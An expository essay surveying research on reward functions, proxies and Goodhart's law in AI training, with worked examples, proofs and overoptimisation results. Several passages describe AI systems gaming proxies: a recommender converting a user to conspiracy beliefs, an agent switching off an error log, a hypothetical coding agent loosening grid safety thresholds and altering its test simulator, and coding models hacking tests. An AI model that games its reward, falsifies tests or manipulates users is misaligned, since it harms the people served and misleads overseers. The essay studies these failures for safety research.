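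*The Reward Hypothesis is False* uses these three kinds of task to reject the hypothesis outright, while Bowling and colleagues conclude that it holds for goals that satisfy their axioms. The two positions differ less over the mathematics than over whether a preference that breaks an axiom still counts as a goal. In the ordinary sense of the word, the taxi firm has a goal, so the hypothesis as Sutton worded it is too strong. This limitation applies to rewards, not to reinforcement learning as a whole, since Skalse and Abate point to specialised training algorithms for all three kinds of task.

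### One number or several

Silver and colleagues accept that tasks can involve several objectives, but argue that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them and that one general method is better than many specialised ones. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a method for any number of rewards is more general, because it can also handle a single reward. They propose that the system keep a separate score for each objective and combine the scores only when it chooses what to do.

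They argue partly from biology, noting that animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and value food more when they are hungry. They concede that evolution selects for reproductive success alone, and that an artificial system trained on one reward might likewise develop several internal objectives. But they think it is more practical for engineers to build those objectives in than to wait for them to emerge.

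The practical arguments are stronger. A system that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas one that has only ever received the combined number has to relearn. For example, a mathematical assistant with separate scores for rigour and originality could adapt quickly when it moves from a mature field to a young one. Separate scores also help people work out what went wrong, because they can see which objective the system sacrificed for another. And the system can recognise a new trade-off and refer it to a person. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory, where the system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost output.

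A system with 21 scores still takes one action at a time, so somebody has to supply a rule that turns the scores into a choice. If the rule satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a single utility function would give the same choices. Keeping the scores separate, however, lets people inspect and change the trade-offs between objectives.

They also don't help with objectives the designers forgot. Silver and colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to develop perception, memory and even the social skill to get children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that the robot could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. A designer can add a penalty for each of these, whether the reward is one number or several, but has to think of it first, and Glukhov notes that a new pet or a toddler may require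 new constraints.

### Standards that change

So far, the standard has stayed fixed while the system acted, but a practice revises its standards, and an AI that works among practitioners may influence the revision. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model to cover this. Their model tracks both the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's cognitive state.

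In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, repeated exposure totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, although the original Bob would never have agreed to it.

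Designers could instead base the reward on Bob's initial preferences. That protects him if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when they record his preferences, the policy that earns the most reward keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy content.

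Acting on people's initial preferences can also lead them to a life they dislike. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI still follows his original wish and keeps him at it.

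Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by changing the person |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even sooner |
| The person at the start | Lock-in, or a result the person comes to hate |
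| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system gets no credit for helping them develop better, and some harmful influence still pays |
| The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, with no planning beyond the next step | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the system is less capable |
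| One version of the person that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it may still change the person |
| Every version of the person, each of which must do at least as well as with no system | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Adjusting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later. Planning further ahead takes that loss into account, but it also lets the system gain from manipulation that works slowly.

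The same choices arise for a practice such as painting. A reward fixed to one period's standards would prevent them from changing. A reward that followed painters' current opinions would have begun to count likeness once painters valued it, but a system trained on that reward could also score higher by persuading painters to admire whatever is easiest to paint. If a change had to satisfy every past and future standard, one like the shift from icons to likenesses might never be accepted.

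Memory solved the translator's problem but does not solve this one. A designer can add Bob's cognitive state to the state of the world, so that the reward depends on it, but must still decide which of his views should count. The mathematics doesn't determine that choice, as Carroll and colleagues show by keeping Bob's numbers and changing the story so that the influence seems desirable. The same numbers could describe a child who hates chess lessons at first and later loves the game. Most people would approve of the teacher and not of the conspiracy feed, because they consider how the preferences changed and whether the new ones are better. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

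### Any behaviour fits some reward

Defenders of the reward hypothesis answer awkward cases by saying that a reward function can reward exactly the right behaviour, whatever that is. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a formula for this. If π* is the desired policy, the reward is +1 whenever the system does what π* would do and −1 otherwise. Philosophers call the parallel move in ethics "consequentialising". A rule such as "keep your promises" becomes a theory about good and bad outcomes if a broken promise counts as a bad outcome.

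The reply is correct as far as it goes. Skalse and Abate confirm that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. This holds even for the translator, since a reward for choosing A both times will produce a consistent manual. That reward penalises someone who uses B throughout, whose work is just as good, but the designer gets acceptable behaviour. A critic therefore can't refute the reward hypothesis by describing one such policy and claiming that no reward could favour it.

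But the formula is of little use to a designer, because it requires knowing the right action in every state. Vamplew and colleagues point out that someone can interpret everything a squirrel does as maximising a reward called "survival", but this doesn't show an engineer how to design a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that if a goal is just a policy, pursuing it intelligently amounts to following instructions.

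The formula also handles imperfect behaviour badly. Training on a hard task rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, not only whether it puts the right one first. In chess, a reward of +1 for the best move and −1 for any other would penalise a slightly inferior move as heavily as giving away the queen. To improve on this, a designer would have to say how bad each mistake is, in positions that nobody has yet analysed. For a proof of an open conjecture, the designer could not write even the simple formula without already having the proof.

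## Why does optimising a proxy come to harm the goal it stood for?

When designers cannot specify the right action for every situation, they train on a proxy, usually one that has correlated with the goal in the past. Long before AI researchers took up the question, economists and social scientists were asking whether such a correlation lasts once people rely on it.

In 1975, writing about attempts to control the money supply, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might cap growth in the money supply because past figures show low inflation whenever the supply grows slowly. Banks and borrowers then find other ways to lend and pay, and slow growth in the official figure stops going with low inflation. In 1979 the psychologist Donald Campbell made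 a harsher claim about social statistics. He argued that the more a number counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Strathern with popularising it.

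Goodhart and Strathern described how a measure stops being informative. Campbell also described how the activity being measured gets worse. A reading test has failed as a measure if it no longer shows which pupils can read. A school harms its pupils if it gives up teaching reading in order to drill for the test. In some of the cases below, a proxy stops being informative even though the goal continues to improve.

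### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a clinic whose registration form rejects patients born on 29 February.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose the developers collect a thousand repairs, test each on ten randomly chosen years, and keep one with a perfect score. A repair that gets one year in thirty wrong still has a 71 per cent chance of a perfect score, so the repair they keep is likely to be somewhat worse than its score suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, count overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law too. An overfitted model matches its training data so closely that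 it does worse on new data.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation goes outside the range in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Programmers whose repairs handle 1996 and 2000 correctly have usually understood the calendar rule, so passing the tests is good evidence that an ordinary repair is correct. The repair that lists only those two years also passes, but hardly any programmer trying to fix the form would write it, so the evidence from ordinary repairs doesn't apply to it.

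In causal failure, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Working software produces few error messages, for example, but if developers reward a drop in the number of messages, an AI can earn the reward by switching off the log. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a correlation among observed outcomes from the consequences of adopting a particular policy. Even a strong positive correlation can be a poor guide to those consequences.

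Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own aims. If the clinic pays a contractor for each repair that passes, the contractor has a reason to find out which years the suite checks and write the repair to pass for those years. The same suite might have worked well if nobody had known about it.

These mechanisms overlap. The list of two years is an extremal failure if a blind search finds it by chance and an adversarial one if a contractor writes it on purpose. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Testing more years makes it less likely that a blind search will pass by luck, and keeping the tests secret helps against the contractor, but neither helps when the AI can switch off a log.

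### Selecting on a score that contains error

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to put into numbers. Let V be how well a candidate does on the goal, X the error in measuring it, and U = V + X the proxy score. Suppose V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a candidate scores 4, what should the developers expect V to be? The goal and the error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half the score, and the answer is 2. In general,

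expected V = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Developers who took the score of 4 at face value will be disappointed but not harmed, because each extra point on the proxy still raises the expected goal value by half a point. A score of 8, for example, predicts a goal value of 4.

The proxy gets worse at telling good candidates apart. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.27 among those who score above 4, because their scores are close together while their errors still differ. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "benign" for this pattern, in which the correlation within the selected group goes to zero as selection tightens but the goal keeps rising.

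Suppose the error is instead occasionally enormous, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding any x above 1. On average, one candidate in a thousand then has an error above 10, while the chance of a goal value above 10 is less than one in 10²³. Almost every candidate who scores above 10 therefore has a huge error and an ordinary goal value.

| Candidates kept | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
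|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Score above 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Score above 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Score above 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Score above 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

The outcome depends on how much a higher goal value raises a candidate's chance of passing the threshold. To score above 10, a candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error above 10, and a candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error above 9. With normal errors, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so selection strongly favours better candidates. With the heavy-tailed error, it is only about 1.4 times as likely, and at a threshold of 100 the better candidate is only 3 per cent more likely to pass.

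A distribution is heavy-tailed, roughly, if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two general results about selecting for high values of a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. In the first, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart", the goal and the error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal then approaches what it would have been with no selection. In the second, the error's tail is very light and the goal has no upper limit, and the expected value of the goal grows without limit.

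El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal that can only lie between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, which sits on the border between light and heavy tails, the goal improves and then levels off, so further optimisation is useless but does no harm. With a power-law error, such as the 1/x³ one, the goal improves and then falls back to its starting average. During the fall, the candidates with the highest scores tend to be worse than others who also passed the threshold, even though the error is independent of the goal. This happens because, under a power law, candidates that need a larger error to pass the threshold also overshoot it by more on average. Under the 1/x³ rule, errors that exceed x average 1.5x. To pass a threshold of 10, a candidate worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those errors average 13.5, for a typical score of 14.5. A candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and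 those errors average 15, so its typical score is higher.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for how much selection is too much when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. If the proxy and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49 per cent of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule does not carry over to other distributions. In another of their examples, the goal also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, and harm begins only when selection reaches about one candidate in four million.

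If the goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, the proxy provably becomes more reliable at the highest scores, where its correlation with the goal approaches 1. This might describe some parts of mathematics. If a few results are worth vastly more than all the others, as Szemerédi's theorem perhaps was, an extremely high score is probably deserved, provided the judges' errors are less extreme than the differences in worth.

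### Ten hours of work

A proxy can also cause harm without any measurement error. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between measured work, a, and unmeasured work, b, and the goal is a × b. At the clinic, a might be hours spent getting tests to pass and b hours spent checking that the reception staff can use the form. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, the best possible result. If the reward is a alone, the worker has a reason to move all ten hours to measured work, and the goal falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

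The goal falls slowly at first. The sixth hour of measured work lowers it only from 25 to 24, but the tenth lowers it from 9 to 0. Up to five hours, more measured work raises the goal, so a manager who had only seen workers spend between one and five hours on it would have found that measured work and good results always rose together. Adding b to the reward with equal weight wouldn't help, because every split of the ten hours would then earn the same reward.

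The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In their model, an employee divides attention among several tasks, the employer sees only noisy measures of some of them, and pay rises linearly with those measures. The employee dislikes effort and risk but will do some work without a bonus. If the tasks compete for attention, a bigger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the others. A fixed wage can then be best, even when the employer could measure one task very accurately. For example, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may reduce the time they spend encouraging curiosity or creative thinking.

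*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI. Tasks still compete, because a system with a limited number of steps or words has fewer left for one task when it uses more on another. The fixed-wage remedy transfers less well, because an employee on a fixed wage still has professional pride and other reasons to do the job, while a constant reward gives a training algorithm nothing to learn from. The nearest equivalent is to leave some of the system's behaviour as earlier training made it.

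Tasks don't always compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) points to the economists' distinction between substitutes, where effort on one task makes the other harder, and complements, where it makes the other easier. If working through the tests teaches the AI what is wrong with the form, the later checks become easier, and rewarding the measured work may improve both.

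Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) made the argument for AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several features of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and all of them draw on limited resources. Each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the last, while each further gain in the measured features requires giving up more of the others. Under these and some further assumptions, optimising the proxy eventually drives the omitted features as low as they can go, and the true value can become arbitrarily low. In the ten-hour example, the goal stops falling at 0 only because of the scale used to measure it. If the goal were log a + log b, which ranks every split in the same order, it would fall without limit as b approached zero.

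Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions fit many real projects, where money, time and attention are scarce. The argument is weaker where the system can preserve the omitted features without using scarce resources. An AI that repairs the function for February would delete the patients' records only by accident or if deletion raised its score, even if the reward doesn't cover those records.

### Hackable rewards

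Both examples depend on a particular model of the goal. Skalse and colleagues ask a more general question: for which pairs of rewards is it impossible for an improvement on one to be a loss on the other? Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under each reward. The pair is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

They prove that if the system can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose its actions partly by chance, then a pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order.

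Their cleaning robot, whose owner values each of three rooms at 1, shows why chance matters. The proxy that leaves out only the kitchen was safe because the robot had to either clean a room or leave it, but it fails if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, is worth 0.5 both on the proxy and to the owner. Cleaning the attic 40 per cent of the time and the kitchen every time is worth 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

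The proof works on the same principle. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and the rewards are the weights. If two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues also show that considering only policies that already do nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not prevent this. Allowing only a finite list of policies helps to a limited extent, because every such list has at least one interesting pair of rewards that is not hackable.

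The theorem covers nearly every proxy because it counts any disagreement in ranking, however small. Suppose the proxy values a clean kitchen at 0.99 instead of 1. Cleaning only the attic, 50 per cent of the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen, 50.3 per cent of the time, scores about 0.498 on the proxy and 0.503 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so the pair of reward functions is hackable, although the loss is only 0.003 of a room.

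The theorem also does not imply that training will go from the better policy to the worse one. A robot that starts out idle and learns to clean the attic and the bedroom raises both returns from 0 to 2, and neither falls along the way. Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy requires only two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, so Wang and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as the case in which optimising a proxy strictly lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

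One response, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is to apply the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. The paper proves that the repaired reward and the true one do not rank these two in opposite orders. This guarantee is much narrower, but it covers the two policies a designer most needs to compare.

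Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan use a similar comparison to define reward hacking. They count a reward function as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy leads to a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

By this definition the cleaning robot does nothing wrong, because it ends up better than it began. The ten-hour example, however, clearly meets the definition. If the reference policy chooses one, two, three, four or five hours of measured work with equal probability, the proxy and the goal rise together within that range, and the goal averages 19. Optimising the proxy reduces the goal to 0.

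A definition of this kind picks out the failures that surprise people, since bad results are expected from a proxy that never tracked the goal. But whether a case counts as hacking depends on the choice of reference. A worker who goes from two hours of measured work to seven has passed the best split, but this doesn't count as hacking because the goal has still risen from 16 to 21. If the reference were five hours, the same seven hours would count, because the goal would have fallen from 25 to 21.

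### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of the proofs about tails assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal, but real errors often aren't. For example, an essay judge who is impressed by confident prose makes the largest errors on essays that are confident and wrong.

Dependence between the goal and the error does no damage of this kind if the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the expected goal then still grows without limit, whatever their correlation, provided the goal varies more than the error. By their formula, each further point of proxy score changes the expected goal by a fixed amount, which is negative only if the proxy and the goal were negatively correlated to begin with. A proxy can therefore start out good and later turn harmful only if the goal and the error are not jointly normal.

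A proxy can fail under extreme selection even when its error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard normal distribution and the error affects only mediocre candidates, those with a goal value between −1 and 1. For these candidates, the error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. At very high proxy scores, mediocre candidates with large errors are much more common than excellent candidates with none, so selection stops finding the excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected goal value tends to 0, but the limit should be 1, because mediocre candidates near the top of their range need a smaller error to reach a high score.

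El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The error again averages zero, and its variance is the same for every goal value, but its tail gets slightly heavier as the goal value gets worse. Very strict selection then favours the candidates whose errors have the heaviest tail, so the expected goal value falls without limit. Checking the proxy for bias and typical accuracy would not reveal the problem.

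In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so selecting for a high proxy drives the goal to its minimum of zero. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. A thinner tail makes large errors rarer, so they occur only at even lower goal values.

Each result below concerns selection from a fixed pool, with the threshold rising without limit.

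| Tails | Relation between goal and error | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| Very light error, goal with no upper limit | Independent | Grows without limit |
| Both normal, goal more variable than error | Any | Grows without limit |
| Exponential error, goal between 0 and 1 | Independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Error much heavier than goal | Independent | Returns to its unselected average |
| Power-law error, exponential goal | Largest errors where the goal is lowest | Falls to its minimum |
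| Error tail heavier the worse the goal | Dependent | Falls without limit |

It is hard to find out which row applies to a real reward. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language systems, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. Optimisation should not make results worse if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, yet experiments at OpenAI had found that heavy optimisation of learned rewards did. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors depend on the goal. Whatever makes a reward model score an answer too highly may also make the answer worse.

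Optimisation can itself create this dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose suggestions gradually shift what its user asks for. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system underestimated how far the user would shift. The measure's correlation with the goal was 0.8, which many designers would accept. Yet the version with the highest measured score scored 986 on the goal, while the best version for the user scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is suggestive, not compelling, but it shows how a test on fixed data can miss harm that a system causes only when it is in use.

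In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from the mathematics of tails. They argue that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because a real error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good result. But the harmful cases also require particular conditions, and not knowing what an error looks like is no evidence that it is of the worst kind. They propose limiting optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This proposal needs only the weaker premise that serious harm is possible, which the proofs do support.

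### Capability

Selection from a fixed pool does not account for a capable AI system's ability to bring about outcomes that were never in the pool. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a system that knows its environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the system reached it.

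One argument holds that catastrophe comes from competence. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, useless but safe. The same robot with superhuman ability and a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. In an imagined example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less able agent could not make either change.

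How much would designers have to convey about the goal to prevent this? Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information, in bits, that the proxy must carry:

bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the average chance that a capable system could bring about an outcome if it tried, calculated for the outcome with the highest average. D grows with the gap between the performance the designers require and what they would get from a system pursuing a random goal. Because most outcomes are out of reach in any particular environment, the proxy has to identify many acceptable ones so that at least one is available.

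The bound can be large or small. Suppose true rewards run from −1 to 1, designers require an average of 0.5, and pursuing a random goal would give about 0.01. D is then roughly 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes, or about the size of a small photo file. The prohibitive figure that Marklund and colleagues reach for their coding agent depends not only on the theorem but also on their guesses that describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes and that the agent would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

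It also assumes that the goal has little structure. In the main proof, the true reward of each outcome is independent of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is. A second theorem allows outcomes within a group to share a reward but keeps the groups independent. Human goals have far more structure than this, and both people and trained models use that structure to judge new cases. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to overcome the problem, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

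Their last theorem is more encouraging. If some of the best uninformed policies differ in how well they turn out, then for any positive amount of information, some proxy carrying no more than that amount beats the uninformed policy, as long as the optimisation pressure is weak enough.

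## How far can a proxy be optimised before results get worse?

If weak optimisation of a proxy helps and strong optimisation can hurt, designers need to know where the turning point lies. In 2022 two groups tried to find it experimentally, using models that are small by today's standards. One group made agents more capable and checked whether the true reward fell. The other varied how hard a language model optimised a learned reward. More recent work supports the second group's main result but complicates that of the first.

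### Capability and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies of three kinds:

- A misweighted proxy covers the right things but gives them the wrong importance, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
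- An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of average journey time.
- A proxy with the wrong scope covers only part of the area that matters, such as the road near a junction.

Pan and colleagues then enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and four of those falls were sudden. The five were one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones, and the only proxy with the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to establish which kind of proxy is generally worst.

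In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose twenty cars travel at 30 metres per second when nobody merges, and one merging car slows everyone, itself included, to 28. Merging gives an average of 28, but a stationary car on the ramp gives 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. Stopping the car therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though that car never reaches the highway. A car either joins the highway or doesn't, which may help explain why the true reward dropped so abruptly.

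In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even for fully trained agents, so a designer would not have noticed the problem by checking the correlation.

Some of these failures depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost to the patient, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The stationary car is harder to defend, but a patient whose insurer pays for the insulin might well prefer the larger network's treatment.

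Recent evidence is mixed on how a model's capability affects proxy exploitation. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, and finds a gap that is smaller for stronger models but never zero. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold in one coding environment, where visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed some ability to model the evaluator when probed directly.

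These results can both be right, because greater ability makes both honest solutions and hacks easier to find. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that moved from hacking to honest solving during training, and sometimes back again. Limiting how many correct attempts could influence each update brought the hacking back sooner. With easier problems, one of the two models never returned to hacking. The turning point therefore depends on how hard the task is for a particular system, and a more capable one may reach it later.

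### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to score a language model at many stages of optimisation. Human raters would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

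The researchers optimised each proxy both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the new policy had moved from the starting one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in twenty, the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 when n is 100.

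With d as the square root of the KL, two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without printing the values, so the table below uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. It sets the proxy score at 1.2d because they found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d.

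| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

On this curve, ten answers give most of the benefit. Going from 147 answers to 60,000 loses a third of it, while the proxy score keeps rising.

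Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The top answer out of a hundred was about a tornado, and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. An average can decline smoothly while individual answers change abruptly, so these curves don't contradict the sudden drops in the traffic task.

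Larger reward models reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparison data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy made little difference to overoptimisation. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, though two sizes are limited evidence.

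Reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n when the two got similar results, so a KL of 10 doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain these peaks. Gao and colleagues attribute them mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers outside the range the reward model was trained on.

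### Newer measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

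Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the peak depends on data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40 per cent over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from an existing model, and did not test the formula by training one.

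Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Language models judged pairs of stories, and a larger judge supplied the gold ratings on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. With one trained judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold judge would prefer the peak version's stories to the later version's about 85 per cent of the time. With an untrained version of the same judge, the policy's rating had a lower peak but ended higher, at 542.

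Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that gave only a verdict produced higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference in ratings. Even so, a designer can't tell from a reward's accuracy on a fixed test how far it can be optimised before results get worse.

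### What a gold score can show

A gold model lets researchers measure the "true" reward as often as they like, so they can locate a peak that a few human ratings would miss. This method shows what happens when a system optimises an imitation of a known standard, but not whether that standard matches what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ, for example when raters choose answers that only appear to meet their intentions.

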